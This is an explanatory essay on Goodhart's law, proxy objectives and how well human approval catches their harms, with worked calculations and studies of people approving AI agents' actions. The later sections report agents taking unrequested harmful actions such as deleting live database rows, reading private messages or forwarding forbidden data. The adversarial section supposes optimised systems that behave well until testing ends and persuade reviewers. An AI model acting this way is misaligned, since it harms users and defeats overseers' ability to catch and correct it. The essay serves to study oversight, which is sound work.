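# Goodhart's Law and the Human in the Loop: Can Human Review Contain the Harms of Proxy Objectives?

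## What are a proxy objective, Goodhart's law and a human in the loop?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a guide once people or machines work to raise it. It comes from monetary policy in the 1970s. It matters for artificial intelligence because most AI systems work by raising or lowering a number their developers chose, usually as a stand-in for something people want but cannot measure directly. A common safeguard against the resulting harms is a human in the loop, a person who takes part in the system's decisions, usually by approving or rejecting what it proposes.

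### A video service and its editor

Suppose a video service wants to recommend videos that are worth its viewers' time. It can't measure that directly, so its engineers design the ranking to increase the number of minutes people spend watching, which they can measure. Before any change to the ranking goes live, an editor reviews what it would promote and accepts or rejects it.

The editor is hypothetical, but the rest is close to what happened at YouTube. In a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that its search and suggestion features had until then favoured videos with many views, which rewarded videos for attracting clicks. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* gives an example of the result. A viewer looking for footage of a famous punch would land on a video of a man in his living room talking about the punch,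 then click on to the next video and the next. The algorithm would count every click as a success. So YouTube switched to watch time. It wrote that when viewers watch more, this "signals to us that they're happier with the content", and it also mentioned more revenue for its partners.

The *goal*, written G, is what people actually want from a system. The *proxy*, or proxy objective, written M, is the measurable stand-in that the system optimises. For the video service, G is something like viewing that people find worthwhile, and M is minutes watched.

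M and G differ even before anyone optimises anything. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, illustrate this with a study that used medical records to find the factors that best predict a stroke. Accidental injury and colonoscopy were among the strongest, though neither makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records showed who had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and been given the billing code for stroke, rather than who had actually had one, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use health care a lot.

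A *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimising M breaks the relation between M and G. Thomas and Uminsky report a claim by Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, that the watch-time objective favoured conspiracy theories because viewers who come to believe that the rest of the media is lying stay on YouTube. This is Chaslot's account, not a measurement. Among ordinary videos, longer viewing may well go with greater satisfaction, but a ranking optimised for viewing time will also favour videos that lengthen viewing without increasing satisfaction.

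It also matters how strongly someone or something selects or changes options to raise the proxy, which is called *optimisation pressure*. An engineer who compares two rankings and keeps the one with more watch time applies a little, while a program that reorders millions of videos for each viewer, all day, applies a great deal. The people who make the videos add their own pressure. YouTube's post mentions creators who had shortened their videos to improve retention rates and others who had lengthened them to collect more minutes. Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, include the term in Goodhart's law itself. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a forum essay, gives as the standard definition that a proxy stops being a good one when it becomes the target of optimisation pressure.

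That wording is too strong if it means that optimising a proxy always does harm. Watch time, for example, may have served viewers better than view counts did. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, refer to recent attempts to distinguish mathematically between cases where optimising a proxy still helps the goal and cases where it harms it. *Overoptimisation* means optimising a proxy past the point where G stops improving and starts to get worse.

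The *specification problem* is the difficulty of writing down an objective that captures the whole goal. YouTube did, in a sense, write down a better objective when it dropped views, but its new measure had gaps of its own. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins on one reason for the problem, which is that nobody can know in advance everything that users will experience, and therefore which metrics would register it.

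### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart was a monetary adviser at the Bank of England in 1971, when the Bank ended its direct ceilings on lending and the large banks ended the cartel that had fixed their interest rates. In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) recalls that the authorities' official index was M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits. Over six months of 1973, M3 grew at an annualised rate of almost 30 per cent, far faster than earlier statistical work implied. Banks competing for market share had raised the rates they paid on deposits while keeping their lending rates low, so at times a firm could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money at another. Officials called this the merry-go-round. It increased M3, but Goodhart judged that much of the increase meant little for the real economy.

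Under the cartel the gap between lending and deposit rates had never moved, so the historical data could not show what would happen when it did. No firm was trying to raise M3, which became unreliable as a side effect of firms seeking interest. The Bank did not follow Goodhart's advice to give more weight to M1, a narrower measure of money that stayed close to its predicted path.

Other central banks had similar experiences after adopting monetary targets. By 1975, according to Goodhart's encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2015), many of the old relationships had failed, and the failures seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the authorities had targeted. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway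 line" and says that it rested on limited observation, without deeper analysis. It is therefore a warning from experience rather than a theorem, and it describes only a tendency.

His entry also notes that while the people under control change their behaviour to meet a target, the controllers may change theirs too. The popular versions leave this out. Authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. In the video service, this applies to the editor, whose employer reports watch time as a success.

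The American social scientist Donald T. Campbell came to a related conclusion. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) discusses how hard it is to tell whether government programmes meant to improve social conditions work. Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, before Goodhart's remark. Campbell's law holds that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more likely the indicator is to damage the activity it was supposed to track. His example was achievement tests, which can indicate general school achievement well where teachers are aiming at general competence.

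Goodhart described a relationship that stops holding, and Campbell added that the activity itself is damaged. Thomas and Uminsky describe a case of both. When England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to find extra staff, or left patients waiting in queues of ambulances. According to official figures, 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but in a survey of patients the share was 69 per cent.

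The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came much later, in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997). Strathern was writing as an anthropologist about what she and others called the audit explosion in British universities, the spread of procedures for evaluating teaching, research and administration. One of her illustrations was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one.

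Applied to machine learning, her condition holds from the first day. As Thomas and Uminsky point out, training a model means adjusting it to improve a chosen number, so the measure is the target by construction. Goodhart himself has returned to the subject. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, model people who alter the information about themselves that a prediction system will use, for instance to obtain a better score. They find that standard cross-validation, in which developers test a model on data they held back from training, does not detect the resulting error. The held-back data come from a time before anybody had a reason to manipulate them. A system can thus pass its usual tests and fail in use, which is one reason to want a person watching. (Later writers distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, and a reviewer's chances differ between them.)

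### The places a person can occupy

"Human in the loop" can refer to a person who sets a system's objective, gives feedback from which a model learns, approves individual actions, monitors a running system with the power to stop it, or audits the results afterwards. Unless otherwise stated, the phrase here refers to people who review a system's decisions. The central case is *action approval*, in which a person accepts or rejects a proposed action without changing the objective. In *objective revision*, a person changes what the system optimises after seeing its results.

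Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight, which helps to sort these roles. They reviewed management research and AI regulation and found that both words were used vaguely and often interchangeably. Control, as they define it, is operational. It takes place before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the fact, or at the level of policy and governance, and serves to detect failures, remedy them or give people incentives to avoid future ones.

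Timing alone does not determine whether an activity counts as control or oversight. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures before release, counts as oversight because it finds faults but some control is still needed to remove them. The classification also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. In Manheim and Homewood's example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end, a manager can describe the inspector as part of one system, with a human in the loop, or as outside oversight of a separate machine. They accept either description, provided that the inspection's purpose and method are clearly documented.

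The table applies their terms to the video service.

| Place | Example | What the decision changes | Control or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Choosing watch time over views | The proxy itself | Control as a design decision, oversight as board policy |
| Feedback for training | Rating sample recommendations | What the model learns to produce | Control |
| Approving actions | Passing or rejecting a ranking change | Whether that change goes live | Control |
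| Monitoring with power to stop | Watching the live ranking and switching it off | How long a failure lasts | Active oversight that triggers a control |
| Auditing afterwards | Examining last quarter's recommendations | Repairs, rules and incentives | Oversight |

Feedback for training is the least obvious entry. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to produce outputs that people rate highly, often using a *reward model* that predicts those ratings. Manheim and Homewood count it as control because it shapes the outputs in advance. It also turns human judgement into a proxy, which has consequences that action approval does not have.

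### Why people expect approval to help

The strongest reason to keep a human in the loop is that people can know things the metric doesn't measure. An editor who sees a ranking change push a medical hoax to the top can recognise it as a hoax, but the number of minutes watched contains no information about that. Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining metrics with qualitative accounts for much the same reason. Manheim and Homewood reach a similar conclusion from engineering. If designers can define every limit in advance, as with an engine's fuel injection pump, a program can enforce the limits without human supervision. Otherwise, somebody has to judge cases as they arise. People therefore turn to a human approver in just those situations where the written objective is incomplete, which is the specification problem again.

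Approval can also prevent harms that an auditor would discover too late to repair. Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer that they catch late, but a video service cannot take back what millions of people have watched. An editor who refuses a harmful change prevents the harm, though this usually causes a delay. Manheim and Homewood add that it can be easier to ensure that a person actively reviews and approves outputs than to build reliable limits into the system beforehand, though human review is often too slow or expensive.

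Human review also makes someone responsible. If an editor signed off on the change, viewers, courts and managers can ask the editor to explain it, and an editor who expects to be asked has a reason to look carefully. Manheim and Homewood treat accountability as a separate requirement that the law sometimes imposes and that good oversight can support but not guarantee.

These are good reasons, but each depends on conditions. The editor must understand what the change will do, have time to think, and be free to refuse. Manheim and Homewood describe a "veneer of human oversight", in which a person merely approves a decision the computer has already made, in a process that nobody designed to respond to a refusal. Even a real power to refuse is not enough if the reviewer seldom uses it, which can happen because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation with too little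 checking. A *shared error*, in which the reviewer goes wrong in the same cases as the proxy, is harder to notice. For example, a persuasive hoax may convince the editor as well as the audience, and more careful reading will not necessarily prevent this.

Manheim and Homewood therefore put the burden of proof on whoever builds or deploys the system. In their view, saying that there is a human in the loop proves little. The developer has to name the risk and explain why the particular reviewer, with the information and time available, would catch it.

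### Two questions about approval

Whether approval "works" can mean two things. Does it stop harmful actions? And does it correct the objective that produces them?

Suppose the ranking system has three possible changes to choose from. Change A adds six minutes of viewing per person by promoting hoaxes, change B adds five by promoting angry quarrels, and change C adds one by promoting videos that viewers are later glad to have seen. The system picks the action *a* with the largest M(*a*), so it proposes A. The editor rejects A, and the system proposes B. If the editor rejects B too, C goes live and the viewers are well served. If the editor is tired or enjoys quarrels and approves B, B goes live instead. In both cases the system will still rank next week's proposals by minutes watched, because the editor's decisions remove actions from the set it may pick from but don't change the function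 M.

Evidence on one question is therefore of little use in answering the other. An editor might reject nine out of ten harmful changes and leave the objective unchanged. YouTube, by contrast, revised its objective in 2012, and the revision did not depend on anyone vetoing a particular video. Its staff had studied the data and concluded that views were a poor estimate of what people got from the site. If they had only removed the misleading punch videos one at a time, the ranking would have kept rewarding clicks.

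## Which of the four kinds of Goodhart failure can a reviewer catch?

A reviewer's chance of catching a Goodhart failure depends on how the proxy fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. It describes a hypothetical regulator who cannot observe the goal and so permits only states of the world in which the proxy reaches some threshold. In the regressional and extremal variants, this selection is enough to make the proxy diverge from the goal. The causal variant also requires the regulator to intervene and change something, and the adversarial variant requires another party with its own goals. Real cases often combine several variants.

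*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that the "regressional" category doesn't sound like the original law. The second objection seems historically fair, since the Bank of England's trouble in 1973 came from firms reacting to new interest rates, not from random error. But the regressional variant is the easiest to calculate, and the calculation shows how much a second opinion helps.

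### Regressional: choosing the error along with the goal

In the regressional variant, M equals G plus a random error E. Options with a high M tend to have a high G but also a high E, so selecting on M selects partly for error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller people tend to play better, but a coach who expects the tallest candidates to be as good as their height suggests will be disappointed.

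Suppose a system chooses the option with the highest M from 100 options, where M is the sum of G and E. G and E are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so M has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest M averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. G and E contribute equally to the variation in M, so on average half of this is G. The winner's expected G is therefore about 1.77, compared with about 0 for an ordinary option.

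The winner is still a good option. Only about one winner in a hundred has a G below 0, which is the expected G of a random choice. A judge who could see G directly would average 2.51. Most of the loss in this example comes from missing better options, and a reviewer who looks only at the winner cannot see those.

A reviewer now forms an independent impression of the winner, R = G + F, where F is another standard normal error, and vetoes the option only if R is negative. About 92 per cent of winners pass, and their average G is 1.85 instead of 1.77. The improvement is small because the reviewer rarely has a reason to object. The vetoed options aren't bad, with an average G of about 0.9. If nothing replaces them, the average result per decision falls from 1.77 to about 1.70. If the system falls back on its second choice, which has an average G of about 1.5, the veto raises the average slightly.

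A stricter reviewer can raise the quality of the actions that pass. A reviewer who requires an R above 1.77 approves about half of the winners, with an average G of roughly 2.1, but then half of the decisions end without an action. The average among approved actions can therefore be high even when the reviewer has refused many good ones.

If the same reviewer rated all 100 options and the system ranked them by M + R, the winner's expected G would rise to about 2.05. (The sum is 2G + E + F, which has a standard deviation of √6, and 2.51 × 2/√6 is 2.05.) The gain over M alone is more than three times the veto's gain among approved options. The ranking uses the reviewer's full rating of every option, whereas the veto uses only a yes or no on one. However, ranking requires 100 judgements instead of one, and it is no longer action approval, since M + R is a new proxy.

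These gains depend on F being independent of E. If a reviewer reads the same dashboard as the system, R equals M. The highest M among 100 options is practically never negative, so this reviewer approves everything and the expected G stays at 1.77.

Partial overlap is nearly as damaging. If the correlation between E and F is 0.5, the reviewer approves more than 99 per cent of the winners, and the average G of approved options rises by less than 0.01. Ranking by M + R also suffers, though less, with an expected G of about 1.90. The winner's E is unusually high, about 1.77 on average, and because the reviewer's errors tend to go the same way, the reviewer overrates the winner by about 0.89. A reviewer with this simple form of shared error may judge ordinary options quite well and still be of little use for the one the system picked, because the selection favoured a mistake the reviewer also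 tends to make.

Online companies face a version of this when they test many changes and launch the ones that did best. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta (2025) point out that the usual estimates of an effect are too high if a company uses the same experiments to select the changes and to evaluate them. A manager who approves a launch after reading the winning experiment's results has seen no independent evidence. A new experiment on the winning change would provide some, because its random errors did not affect the selection.

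### The optimiser's curse and Goodhart's Curse

The gap between 3.55 and 1.77 is an instance of the *optimiser's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006) described it in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of each option and recommend the option with the highest estimate. They found that people who follow such recommendations should expect disappointment even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each one is right on average for its own option.

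*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example. Three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is also 0.85. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten, because with more options it is more likely that at least one estimate is far too high by chance.

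The proof is short. Call the estimates V and the true values μ. Let *i* be the option with the highest estimate and *j* the option with the highest true value. Then

V*ᵢ* − μ*ᵢ* ≥ V*ᵢ* − μ*ⱼ* ≥ V*ⱼ* − μ*ⱼ*.

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than *j*, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than *i*. The last expression averages zero because *j* does not depend on the estimates and its estimate is unbiased. The first expression, the disappointment, therefore averages at least zero.

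Disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option is then chosen more often, but it shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces the wrong figures to a simulation error. For three options with true values of −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. With values of −2, 0 and 2, it is still 0.21, even though the best option is chosen 92 per cent of the time.

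Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with the value expected beforehand, which pulls high estimates down. In the example with 100 options, this amounts to halving every M. The winner's estimate is then correct on average, but the same option wins because halving doesn't change the order.

The adjustment can still change a reviewer's answer. Suppose the action is worth carrying out only if G exceeds 2 units. The M of 3.55 suggests that it is, but the expected G is only 1.77. A reviewer who knows that the option had the highest M of 100 should therefore refuse it, even without any other information about it. Smith and Winkler suggest that the curse may be one reason why people who review analyses become sceptical, and they call their method "disciplined skepticism". A program could apply the same discount, so human reviewers have no special advantage here.

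Adjustment also changes which option wins if some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, a page in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes five actions worth $10 each, estimated with a standard error of $2, and five that lose $20 each, estimated with a standard error of $100. About nine times in ten, one of the losing actions will look best. A reviewer has a good chance of finding the problem by asking how the analysts arrived at the winning figure, but no chance if they see only the figure.

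The remedy needs a reliable prior, a description of how values and errors are distributed before anyone looks at the estimates. Ben-Haim asks where these distributions are supposed to come from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, coined the term *Goodhart's Curse* for the way the optimiser's curse and Goodhart's law combine when a powerful system searches a very large set of options for a high M. Even without ill will, the system can end up choosing an option for which M overstates G, because very high values of M are most likely to occur among such options. If its designers add a correction for this, the search will tend to find options for which the correction is wrong.

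Arbital describes a hypothetical system that treats its picture of human values as incomplete and a shout of "stop" as evidence about them. Its designers have defined human values by some property of human brains, and the definition is subtly wrong. Once the system has learned every fact about brains that the definition depends on, it is no longer uncertain about human values as defined, so a shout gives it no reason to stop. This thought experiment doesn't show that real systems will behave this way, but it does identify a weakness in designs where a person's objection counts only as information. A veto that physically blocks the action would still work.

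The harm from selecting for errors depends on how the errors are distributed. According to Arbital, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and with normal distributions the option with the highest M is still the best choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how likely very large differences between M and G are (the tail of the distribution of the difference). They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising M too far is useless for G, from a strong one, under which it harms G.

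A veto helps more against rare, gross errors than against the small errors present in every estimate, provided the reviewer doesn't share the gross errors. Suppose each option in the example has a 1 per cent chance of an error of +10 in place of the usual one. In about 63 per cent of searches, at least one of the 100 options has this error, and an option with it wins. The winner's G then averages only about 0.3. The independent reviewer vetoes about 40 per cent of these winners, compared with 8 per cent in the original example.

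### Extremal: unfamiliar cases

In the extremal variant, optimisation leads to cases far outside the range in which people learned that M correlates with G. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A scout who extended the usual relation between height and skill would have rated him above every other player, but anyone who met him would have seen that the rating was wrong.

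Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In *model insufficiency*, the true relation is the same everywhere, but the proxy captures only a simplified version of it. Suppose the benefit from watching *t* minutes of video a day is *t* − *t*²/200, and a service has data only on people who watch for up to 20 minutes. The second term subtracts only 0.5 at 10 minutes and 2 at 20, so engineers might reasonably drop it and use *t* as the proxy. But the true benefit peaks at 100 minutes and falls back to zero at 200, while the proxy keeps rising. Manheim and Garrabrant say machine learning models often have this fault, because terms that are tiny in the observed region can dominate outside it.

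In a *change of regime*, the relation between M and G changes beyond some point. In their model, G equals M + *x* when M is at most *a*, and M + *y* when M is higher. If *y* is much lower than *x*, G drops suddenly once M passes *a*. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds above those it can handle. A table relating measured wind speed to damage might be accurate for every ordinary storm but badly wrong for a hurricane.

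A reviewer has a better chance of catching an insufficient model than a change of regime. With an insufficient model, the ordinary data contain a trace of the missing term, and the reviewer may also know about it from other sources. An editor doesn't need statistics to suspect that 200 minutes of video a day is too much for most people. With a change of regime, the model fits the ordinary data perfectly, so the data contain no sign of the problem. The reviewer's judgement also comes from ordinary cases and may fail at the same point as the proxy, producing a shared error like the one caused by a common dashboard.

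In both forms, a reviewer can see that the proposal is strange. The reviewer can refuse proposals far outside past experience without knowing what would go wrong, and refusing in time prevents the harm. But this rule may also reject excellent proposals, since they may look strange too. It also fails when a proposal combines individually familiar features in a new way.

Past success gives little reassurance here. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the proxy M may seem to work under weak optimisation, then fail with little or no warning when optimisation becomes strong. An editor who has approved 500 modest ranking changes without regret has therefore learned very little about how the first radical change will turn out.

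They also ask whether anyone could trust a prior to predict problems in proposals "highly optimized to look good to that specific prior", and they answer that human judgement certainly couldn't be trusted to do so. Being optimized to look good to the judge is a stronger condition than having an extreme value of M. If engineers have tuned a ranking only for watch time, nobody has selected it for its appeal to the editor, and the editor's judgement may still be useful. But if the engineers make small changes after every rejection and resubmit the ranking until it passes, they are also selecting for the editor's approval, and the editor's blind spots begin to matter as much as the metric's flaws.

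Limiting the search beforehand can help protect the reviewer. Demski and Garrabrant describe *quantilisation*, in which a system takes a distribution of actions that people already trust and picks at random from the top fraction *f*, as ranked by M. If M overstates G by no more than *c* on average across the trusted distribution, it overstates G by no more than *c*/*f* on average for the chosen actions. With *f* at 1 per cent, the limit is 100 times *c*, which covers the worst case, where all the error is in the top 1 per cent. The proposals that reach the reviewer would at least resemble things people have done. Demski and Garrabrant are cautious about the method because someone has to supply the trusted distribution, and because a user can keep accepting more risk for better apparent performance until the system fails.

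### Causal: when acting breaks the link

In the causal variant, M and G are correlated until somebody intervenes to raise M, which breaks the correlation. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three forms of it:

- *Metric manipulation.* The regulator changes M directly, like a teacher who raises the grades without teaching anything.
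- *Intermediary intervention.* The regulator changes something on the path between G and M. Suppose satisfied viewers tend to switch on notifications, which bring them back to watch more. Watch time then reflects satisfaction. If the service switches notifications on for everyone, watch time goes up, satisfaction need not, and the two no longer move together.
- *Shared cause intervention.* The regulator changes something that affects both. If scores on two tests both depend partly on general skill at taking tests, and a teacher trains that skill in everybody, the remaining differences on one test will say less about the other.

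A shared cause intervention is not necessarily worse than doing nothing. The students may well do better on both tests. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that an extreme intervention can be less effective than a moderate one, and that pushing further on the same metric may become counterproductive.

This kind of failure is awkward for a reviewer because all the evidence in the proposal may be correct. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of windmills. A planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build, but many windmills in one area can slow the wind enough to make the model wrong. An official who checks the wind map before approving the project will find no mistake in it, because the map becomes inaccurate only as a result of the approval. The harm may also come from the total number of windmills rather than any single one, so a series of approvals can add up to a project that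 no reviewer would have approved all at once.

To catch this, the reviewer has to ask whether M would still correlate with G if somebody raised M in the proposed way. Answering requires knowledge of the mechanism. Sometimes people already have it, as when they know that changing grades doesn't teach pupils mathematics. In less obvious cases, the reviewer needs a trial. The video service could switch on notifications for a random sample of viewers and later ask viewers with and without them how satisfied they are. The trial has to measure satisfaction, because watch time alone would make the notifications look like a success.

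Rejecting the action at the right moment would prevent the harm in all three forms, but the reviewer usually has no grounds to do so until the effects appear, after the action has gone ahead. Approval works better here in stages, with a small reversible step first and a second decision after its results are in. But a limited trial can miss effects that only arise at full scale, just as the planner would learn little about a hundred windmills from building one.

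### Adversarial: a proposer who benefits from a yes

In the adversarial variant, another party, the agent, has its own goal and knows, or can guess, how the regulator will choose. Manheim and Garrabrant give a model of this, which they associate with Campbell's law. The regulator's metric is M = G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is another factor that raises the score. The agent favours options with a high value of G*ₐ* × X, where G*ₐ* is the agent's goal.

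If X is positive as often as negative, this product has no correlation with G*ₐ* across all options, because a high product can come from two positive numbers or from two negative ones. But the regulator then keeps only the options with a high M, which mostly have a positive X. Among these, a high product means a high G*ₐ*. The regulator's selection therefore gives the agent what it wanted, and X now reflects the agent's interest more than noise.

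When the regulator rewards M, a second group of cases arises. Manheim and Garrabrant tell of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras to kill. They call the history "supposed", so it is best to treat the story as an illustration.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) gives a documented case from electricity markets, some of which use a known mathematical procedure to set production and prices. An owner of power plants or lines who knows the procedure can schedule maintenance to move prices in its own favour, as the energy company Enron did, legally. A person who had to approve each maintenance plan would have had trouble noticing, because power plants do need maintenance and one plan looks much like another. The profit came from how the timing affected prices, which an engineer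 checking the plan would have had no reason to examine.

Such a reviewer can still veto options, but the proposer can adapt to the veto. In the example with 100 options, about half would give the independent reviewer a positive signal. A proposer who can predict the signal can therefore choose whichever of those 50 or so options serves it best. If its interests are unrelated to G, the chosen option's expected G is only about 0.56, compared with 1.77 when the system simply maximised M. If its interests run against G, the expected G is lower still. The reviewer applies the same rule as before and makes no more errors, but the rule gives far less protection because the proposer knows it.

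The proposer doesn't have to be a person. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a large enough search space of possible programs will contain some that follow adversarial strategies, even if nobody put them there. They add that such failures are especially hard to detect early, since an adversary has reason to behave well until testing ends. Their argument is about what a search could find, and they do not measure how often this happens. Training a system directly on human approval raises a related danger, because the training selects for whatever persuades reviewers.

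Evidence that the proposer doesn't control helps a reviewer most in these cases. For the maintenance plans, the reviewer could compare the dates with market prices and the owner's contracts. Unpredictable checks also help, because the proposer cannot easily prepare for them. Both protections weaken as the reviewer makes more decisions, because the proposer learns something from each one about what passes.

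### What review needs in each case

Demski and Garrabrant suggest, as a rule of thumb, that the four variants appear in order as optimisation becomes more powerful, with regressional effects first, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial ones. They warn against assuming that a solution to some variants also solves the rest. If the order is right, a review process that developed around weak systems will have had most of its practice with noisy estimates, where the winning option is usually acceptable anyway. The table lists the conditions for each variant, with the two extremal forms on separate lines.

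| Variant | What review needs in order to help | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Information with errors independent of the proxy's, ideally about many options | The reviewer relies on the same data, or sees only the winner |
| Extremal: model insufficiency | Knowledge of the factor that the proxy leaves out | The reviewer uses the same simplified picture |
| Extremal: change of regime | Readiness to refuse unfamiliar proposals without proof of harm | The proposal looks ordinary, or past success has made the reviewer confident |
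| Causal | Knowledge of the mechanism, or a trial that measures more than the proxy | The harm appears only after approval or at full scale |
| Adversarial | Evidence the proposer doesn't control and checks it can't predict | The proposer has learned what the reviewer accepts |

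## How often do people stop a harmful action they are asked to approve?

The reviewers in the calculations above examined every proposal and judged it honestly, but people who approve the actions of real systems often do less. Much of the recent evidence comes from AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents ask the user for permission before a risky step, which is the simplest form of action approval.

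### One dangerous command in a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) caught the command, with a sampling error of about two percentage points in either direction.

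Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. It looks as if people got used to clicking "yes", but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly.

Anthropic had an interest in a low catch rate, because it sells Claude Code and published the result to explain why an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, would replace most prompts. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The experiment is therefore more useful as evidence that the catch rate can be very low than as an estimate of the rate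 among developers at work.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 per cent contained a severe harmful action, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly asked for. This isn't the overall failure rate of manual approval, because the sample contained only flagged sessions and a model graded them, but it does suggest that serious harm gets past approvers outside the laboratory too. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

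### What approval rates can show

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but it can't be established from the approval rate alone. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent. A user who approves 97 per cent refuses 30 requests in 1,000 and may still approve the harmful one. Measuring how often users stop harmful actions requires knowing which requests are harmful.

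The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. One explanation is that users pay more attention to plans. They see a plan while they are thinking about the task, and it describes in ordinary language what the agent will do, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work and covers a single command. Another explanation is that plans contain more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't measure how often users catch harmful actions either.

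If the first explanation is right, it matters for proxy objectives because users can compare a plan with their goal more easily than they can compare individual commands with it. A user who wanted a slow program fixed can see that a plan to delete the slow feature isn't what they wanted, while the commands that delete it may all look normal. But the data don't show whether users reject the plans they should reject.

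Many actions run without anyone being asked to approve them. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval prompts. The human catch rate for these actions is zero because no one reviews them before they run.

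### Smaller experiments with higher catch rates

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 belonged to the assigned task and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task.

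Their decisions depended heavily on how helpful an action looked. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, while only seven approved a public post saying the user was travelling.

Another group of 35 first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the people asked to approve every action. However, they approved 67 per cent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared, but it does not support the idea that people review more carefully when they have fewer prompts to answer. Participants reported similarly high levels of control under all the designs.

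Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain the information a reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later it asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

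In one experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0 per cent of the harmful requests. When they also saw the original instructions and a log of every earlier step, they approved 32.5 per cent. With a third display, which linked the same facts to the action's consequence, they approved 24.2 per cent, but the difference from the second display could be due to chance. The researchers did not register their analyses in advance and describe them as exploratory.

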